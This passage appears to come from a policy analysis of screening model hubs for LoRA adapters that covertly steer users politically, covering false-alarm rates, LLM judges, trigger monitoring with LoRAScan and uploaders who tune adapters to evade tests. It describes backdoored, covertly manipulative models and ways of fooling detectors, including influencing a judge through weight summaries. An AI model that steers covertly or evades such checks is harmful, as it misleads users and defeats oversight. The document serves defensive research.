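The most practical objection is that disclosure may not protect the people the adapter influences. A notice on Hugging Face reaches the developer who downloads the adapter, but not the users of the developer's chatbot. The experiment by Fisher and colleagues suggests that a notice may not protect even the users who see it. A disclosure rule can help developers avoid an adapter they don't want and give a hub fair grounds for removing a deceptive one. To inform voters, the notice would also have to appear in the chatbot they use.

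## How many false alarms would screening a whole hub raise?

Suppose one adapter in 10,000 covertly steers its users, and a hub has a test that catches 85% of these and wrongly flags 2.2% of harmless adapters. Screening the whole hub would raise about 260 false alarms for every steering adapter found. Harmless adapters are so much more common that they would produce nearly all the flags, even with an error rate as low as 2.2%.

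### From error rates to precision

Precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on the detection rate d, the false positive rate f, and the prevalence p, which is the share of all adapters that steer covertly.

precision = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

If a hub has 100,000 adapters and 10 of them steer, the test flags on average 0.85 × 10 = 8.5 steering adapters and 0.022 × 99,990 ≈ 2,200 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged adapters that steer, is 8.5 / 2,208.5, or about 0.4%.

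The error rates come from Bulut's weight summaries of full fine-tunes. Those summaries failed on LoRA adapters, so the rates may not hold for political adapters. Bulut's output comparison, which requires running the model, has almost the same two error rates on LoRA adapters. The prevalence is an assumption, since nobody has measured it.

| Share of adapters that steer | Steered adapters found | False alarms | Precision |
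|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 850 | 2,178 | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 85 | 2,198 | 3.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.5 | 2,200 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.85 | 2,200 | 0.04% |

Prevalence also depends on what the hub counts as steering. Small accidental slants could be much more common than deliberate loyalties. If the hub counts them, its precision will look better, but most of its correct flags will be for accidental slants.

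A search can find rare targets if they are easy to confirm. Düzgün found malicious repositories at a rate of about one in 650,000, and the search worked because a Windows program hidden after the last matrix is easy to confirm. Evidence of a political slant is rarely that decisive.

### How accurate would the test have to be?

For half of all flags to be right, the test has to flag as many steered adapters as harmless ones. With the same detection rate and prevalence, that requires a false positive rate of 8.5 / 99,990, or about 0.0085%, which is about 260 times lower than 2.2%. A hub could lower the rate by flagging only the adapters with the most suspicious scores, but it would then miss more steered adapters. The malware detector that Montaruli and colleagues tested on PyPI lost about half its detections when they cut false positives only tenfold.

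Showing that a test is this accurate takes a very large trial. If the test's false positive rate is f, the chance of seeing no false positives among n harmless adapters is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/f. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, the hub needs to test about 30,000 harmless adapters and get no false positives. If it gets one, it needs about 47,000.

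Published trials are far smaller. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that labels models "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean". In a test on 22 models, it labelled four of the five backdoored ones "backdoored". It labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models. A hub that investigated only the models labelled "backdoored" would have had no false alarms, but one that also investigated the "suspicious" models would have had to check all 22. The result is weaker still because the scanner's developers refined its rule on these same models.

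| Trial | Errors on clean models | Highest plausible false positive rate (95% confidence) | False alarms per 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, "backdoored" verdicts only | 0 of 17 | 16% | 16,000 |
| Bulut, output comparison on LoRA adapters | 1 of 48 | 9.5% | 9,500 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, each base model | 0 of 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
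| Bulut, weight summary of full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 4.1% | 4,100 |
| A trial large enough for a hub | 0 of 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A hub could train the 30,000 adapters itself. Bulut needed 38.5 hours on one workstation to train and check 1,520 versions of a model with 270 million weights. At that pace, 30,000 versions would take about a month, and the same number for a model with 8 billion weights would take far longer. But adapters from one laboratory resemble one another much more than adapters uploaded by unrelated users do.

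A better trial would draw 30,000 adapters at random from the hub and investigate every flag. At the assumed prevalence, only about three of them would steer, too few to distort the result much. But a threshold that works for one base model can fail on another, so each base model may need its own trial, and even all of Google's models together have only 38,865 adapters in Hugging Face's derivatives table.

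### Hidden intentions at low prevalence

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether language models can recognise covert influence in other models' answers. They defined ten kinds of hidden intention, such as commercial promotion and political manipulation, and instructed two small open-weight models to show each kind on certain topics. In the political set, the models promoted far-right views in answers about immigration and far-left views in answers about equality. Each set had about 400 answers, roughly half of them manipulative.

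Eleven language models then judged the answers under two conditions. In one, the judge knew which kind of manipulation to look for. In the other, it had to decide whether an answer contained any hidden intention at all. These are some of the results for political manipulation:

| Judge | Harmless answers flagged, kind known | Harmless answers flagged, kind unknown | Manipulative answers missed, kind known | Manipulative answers missed, kind unknown |
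|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.0% | 24.6% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.6% | 9.7% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.0% | 94.4% | 2.0% | 0% |
| o3 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 3.4% | 23.9% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 0% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

When half the answers are manipulative, precision is near 99% even with a 1% false positive rate. Srivastav and colleagues calculated how quickly precision falls when manipulation is rare. If one answer in 1,000 is manipulative, GPT-4.1's detection and false positive rates give a precision of 9% when it is told what to look for and 0.4% when it isn't. The researchers conclude that auditors will either face a flood of false alarms or miss rare manipulation, and that neither newer models nor models that reason at length solve the problem.

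This conclusion is a little too pessimistic for political screening. A hub can tell the judge to look for political steering, and the judges did well when told this. But the hub should avoid adding other tasks, because when Srivastav and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all ten definitions at once, it flagged 88% of the harmless answers in the political set. Judges newer than GPT-5.4 may also do better. However, extremist views in a single answer are much easier to spot than slightly warmer wording for one party.

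These rates also apply to single answers, while a hub can ask each adapter hundreds of questions. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and the hub asks 400 questions. A harmless adapter would then get about four flags. If the hub acts only on adapters with 15 or more flags, chance would produce about two false alarms per 100,000 adapters. An adapter that slants a tenth of its answers would get about 43 flags, so the hub would almost certainly catch it.

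That would be accurate enough, but the calculation assumes the judge's mistakes are independent. A harmless adapter trained to summarise parliamentary debates might cause the judge to make the same mistake repeatedly. Comparing the adapter's answers with the base model's would remove the mistakes both cause, but not those that come from the adapter's harmless training. Nobody has measured how often this happens with real adapters.

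### Adding a second test

A hub could run a quick test on every adapter and a more careful one on those it flags, as CrowdStrike's check for backdoored adapters does. If the second test catches 90% of steered adapters and flags 1% of harmless ones, it would keep 7.65 of the 8.5 steered adapters flagged by the first test and 22 of the 2,200 false alarms. Precision would rise from 0.4% to 26%, while overall detection would fall from 85% to 76.5%.

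This works only if the two tests make independent mistakes, and Bulut's results suggest they may not. Bulut's language model wrongly flagged 12 of 960 clean fine-tunes. A simple script that read the same summaries flagged 8 of those 12 (67%), but only 61 of all 960 (6%). The script was therefore about ten times as likely to flag one of those 12 as it was to flag an average clean fine-tune.

| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second test also flags | False alarms left | Precision |
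|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent mistakes) | 22 | 26% |
| 10% | 220 | 3.4% |
| 67% (the overlap in Bulut's experiment) | about 1,470 | 0.5% |

Repeating the same test is even less useful. When Bulut submitted 31 summaries to the language model a second time, the model gave the same verdict as before on all 31.

Two tests that use different evidence should share fewer false alarms than two readings of one summary. A hub might examine the weights first and then question only the models that this test flags. Both tests could still flag the adapter for parliamentary debates, because its training would change the weights linked to political words and the answers to political questions. The second test also can't catch a steered adapter that the first one missed.

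### Computing costs and reviewer hours

For a broad slant, people's time will probably be scarcer than computing power. Suppose the hub tests each adapter with 400 pairs of questions, such as the same request about two rival parties. The adapter generates 800 answers at about 350 tokens each, including the question, or 280,000 tokens in total. The judge processes about 1,000 tokens per pair, which adds 400,000. The hub can reuse the base model's answers for every adapter of that model. At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, testing costs $0.68 per adapter, or $68,000 for 100,000 adapters.

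A shorter test is much cheaper. Bulut's typical review used 8,500 input tokens and 299 output tokens and took 11.7 seconds. At the same assumed price, 100,000 reviews would cost about $900, plus the cost of preparing the summaries. Using the most capable judges may cost several times as much.

If a reviewer needs an hour to read an adapter's flagged answers, compare them with its page and record a decision, the 2,200 false alarms from one test would take 2,200 hours. That is well over a year of full-time work and would cost $132,000 at $60 an hour. A second test could cut the review time to about 30 hours if its mistakes were independent of the first test's, but only to about 1,470 hours if they overlapped as much as in Bulut's experiment. Reviewers who can recognise a slant in Hungarian or Filipino politics are also harder to find than computing power.

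New uploads would keep adding work. The growth in Qwen derivatives and Qwen's share of all adapters suggest that Hugging Face gains very roughly 300 adapters a day. One test would then raise six or seven false alarms a day and find a steered adapter about every 39 days. With 259 of every 260 flags false, a reviewer could easily start dismissing them unread.

When screening for a narrow loyalty, however, computing would run out first. Lelle points out that the cost of questioning an adapter grows in proportion to the number of prompts. The search described earlier, over 200 principals and 10 conditions, takes 40,000 conversations per adapter. At 2,000 tokens each, that costs $80 per adapter, or $8 million for the whole hub.

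### Which adapters to test

A hub can reduce the work by testing fewer adapters. The table uses the same single test throughout. The numbers of hosted and reported adapters are invented, and so is the number of reported adapters that steer (2 of 40).

| Adapters tested | Number | Steered adapters among them | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 10 | 2,200 | 0.4% |
| Top 10% by downloads | 10,000 | 1 | 220 | 0.4% |
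| Top 1% by downloads | 1,000 | 0.1 | 22 | 0.4% |
| Those running in hosted services | 500 | 0.05 | 11 | 0.4% |
| Those that users report | 40 | 2 | 0.8 | 67% |

Testing the most downloaded adapters first covers more users per hour of review, but it improves precision only if popular adapters are more likely to steer. In Kliukovkin's census, the top 1% of adapters received 30% of recent downloads, so the hub could cover that share by testing just those adapters and raise only 22 false alarms. This approach would miss adapters whose reach or influence doesn't show in their download counts.

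Hosted services partly solve this problem. A company that runs adapters for its customers can see how many conversations each one handles and test the exact version in use. This doesn't cover adapters that people run on their own machines.

Reports raise precision because a reported adapter is more likely to steer than a random one. However, somebody has to notice the slant first, and political opponents may report adapters they merely dislike. If only 1 in 1,000 reported adapters steered, precision would fall back to 3.7%. Asking people to include the questions and answers that prompted their reports would discourage careless reporting and let the reviewer try the same questions.

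A hub could combine these approaches by testing an adapter when it passes a certain number of downloads, enters a hosted service or attracts a well-documented report. It would also need to retest the adapter whenever its files change.

### What a flag should lead to

The right response to a flag depends on how likely it is to be correct. At 0.4% precision, automatic removal would punish about 260 honest uploaders for each steered adapter it removed. Removal would make sense only if leaving a steered adapter online were at least about 260 times as bad as removing a harmless one. At 26% precision, the ratio falls to about three.

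| Evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| One automatic test | Run another test and publish nothing |
| Two automatic tests | Have a person review the answers and question the uploader privately |
| A reviewer confirms a clear, undisclosed slant | Ask the uploader to correct the page, and add a label if they don't |
| The uploader conceals the slant again, or the adapter encourages violence | Remove the adapter and warn people who downloaded it |

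A public label of "possible political bias" would be wrong about three times in four even after two independent tests, and it could hurt an uploader's reputation or business. A confirmed label should name the subject and the direction of the slant.

Asking the uploader privately takes little effort and often resolves the case, because an honest uploader can explain the training data or correct the adapter's page. The question should include examples of the slanted answers. Asking also alerts a dishonest uploader, so the hub should save the files and test results first.

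Delaying publication is most useful for new uploads because nobody depends on them yet. Automatic tests might take minutes, while a human review could take days. For an existing adapter, a temporary quarantine like PyPI's would be reasonable if the possible harm were serious, but it could break applications that download the file each time they start.

Removing an adapter from a hub doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. When Hugging Face blocked the five malicious models Düzgün had found, Dobler (2026) advised readers of *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* to check which models were on their computers. A hub could email the account holders who downloaded a steered adapter, but many downloads are anonymous.

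### Running a suspect adapter more safely

Someone who needs an adapter can reduce the risk without knowing whether it steers users politically. The simplest precaution is to keep the adapter as a separate file instead of merging it into the base model, and to send political questions to the base model alone. A medical chatbot loses little by answering questions about elections without its medical adapter. This precaution fails if the slant appears in conversations that don't look political, and it doesn't remove the base model's own political bias.

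Another option is to monitor each prompt. Obidov and Guo (2026), in *LoRAScan*, describe a method that watches for a sudden reaction inside the adapter. The matrix A in each part of the adapter first compresses the model's internal activity into a few numbers. For every prompt, LoRAScan records the size of this activity at each token and computes a spike score:

s = M ln(1 + M/a)

where M is the largest value at any token and a is the average. If the average is 1 and the largest value is 2, the score is 2.2. If a trigger raises the largest value to 6 and the average to 1.25, the score jumps to 10.5.

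Before anyone uses an adapter, LoRAScan runs 40 ordinary prompts through it and selects the 5% of adapted matrices whose scores vary least. For each new prompt, it adjusts the scores for each matrix's usual range, averages them, and rejects the prompt if the average is far above normal. The user needs no examples of triggers or backdoored adapters.

On 75 backdoored adapters for five base models, LoRAScan rejected 98.5% of prompts with a trigger and passed 96.6% of clean ones. The rejection rate depended heavily on choosing the steadiest matrices. It fell to 55% with a random 5% of the matrices and to 81% with all of them. Setup took about 12 seconds per adapter, and each check took about 30 milliseconds.

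It rejected 3.4% of clean prompts, well above the roughly 0.1% that its threshold should allow if scores followed a normal distribution. This is another reason hubs should measure error rates on large samples. But a false alarm does less harm here than on a hub, because it affects one prompt instead of an uploader's whole adapter. An operator could have the base model answer the rejected prompt.

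LoRAScan would be little help against a constant slant. If the adapter always describes one party more warmly, the 40 ordinary prompts may already trigger that behaviour, leaving no spike to detect. The method also needs access to the separate adapter, so a chatbot's users can't apply it.

Methods that alter the model or its output did worse in the same experiments. Further training on clean examples reduced the backdoors' average success rate from 97% to 9%, but made the unwanted behaviour more common on ordinary prompts. With CleanGen, which replaces words that the suspect model is much more likely to produce than a trusted one, the backdoors still worked on 56% to 100% of triggered prompts, depending on the model and the behaviour. In principle, CleanGen could also weaken a constant slant.

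### Uploaders who know the test

A published test lets an uploader check an adapter privately and revise it until it passes. They might weaken the slant, limit it to a subject or language the test doesn't cover, or train the adapter to avoid the warning sign. Obidov and Guo expect attackers to try this against their own method. If such changes cut detection from 85% to 20%, the hub would find 2 of the 10 steered adapters and still raise 2,200 false alarms.

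None of the error rates used here come from experiments with attackers who knew the test. Bulut adds that the language model reads a summary derived from weights the uploader controls, so the uploader might be able to influence the model's verdict directly.

A hub can make adaptation harder by keeping some questions secret and changing them regularly. Uploaders who appeal still need to see the evidence against them, so the hub could disclose the questions used in a case and then retire them. Each new set of questions would need its own check for false alarms, which the hub could run on the same 30,000 adapters.

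Attackers could also overload the reviewers by uploading many harmless adapters designed to fail the test. A thousand of these would take 1,000 hours to review at an hour each. Placing limits on new accounts and reviewing near-identical uploads together would help.
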